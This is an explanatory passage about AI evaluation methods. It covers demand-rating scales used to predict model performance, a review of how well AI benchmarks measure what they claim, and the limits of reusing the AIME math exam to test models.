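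In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by rating the questions instead of calibrating them on a group. They use 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, with levels that start at 0 and run to 5 or above. A language model rates each question using written descriptions of the levels. The researchers then measure how often a system succeeds at each level and define its ability as the level where it succeeds about half the time.

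Such scales allow an exam result to be broken down by the demands of each question. A world-history essay might need a lot of knowledge and a moderate amount of planning, while a mathematics problem might need little knowledge but a lot of reasoning. If a model fails the essay, its results on other questions can help to show which demand caused the failure. Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether models would answer individual questions correctly, including on types of task that the prediction method had not seen. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on the questions' wording.

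This approach also relies on an assumption, that two questions with the same ratings should be about equally hard for a model. The assumption will fail if the scales miss something important, such as whether the model has to match a text to a table. But researchers can test it by making predictions from the ratings and counting the errors. They can't test an exam percentile this way, because it includes no prediction about what the model will do next.

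In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a team of 29 reviewers to examine whether 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences measure what their makers claim. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, so many published differences could be due to chance. To improve existing benchmarks, the reviewers recommend that designers define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that represent all of it, and analyse models' errors.

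The AIME, an American mathematics competition, is an example of what can go wrong when researchers reuse a human exam to test a model. Candidates sit it without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles the same kinds of problem with larger numbers. The exam's writers had no reason to test this, because they were trying to find out which students were good at mathematics.
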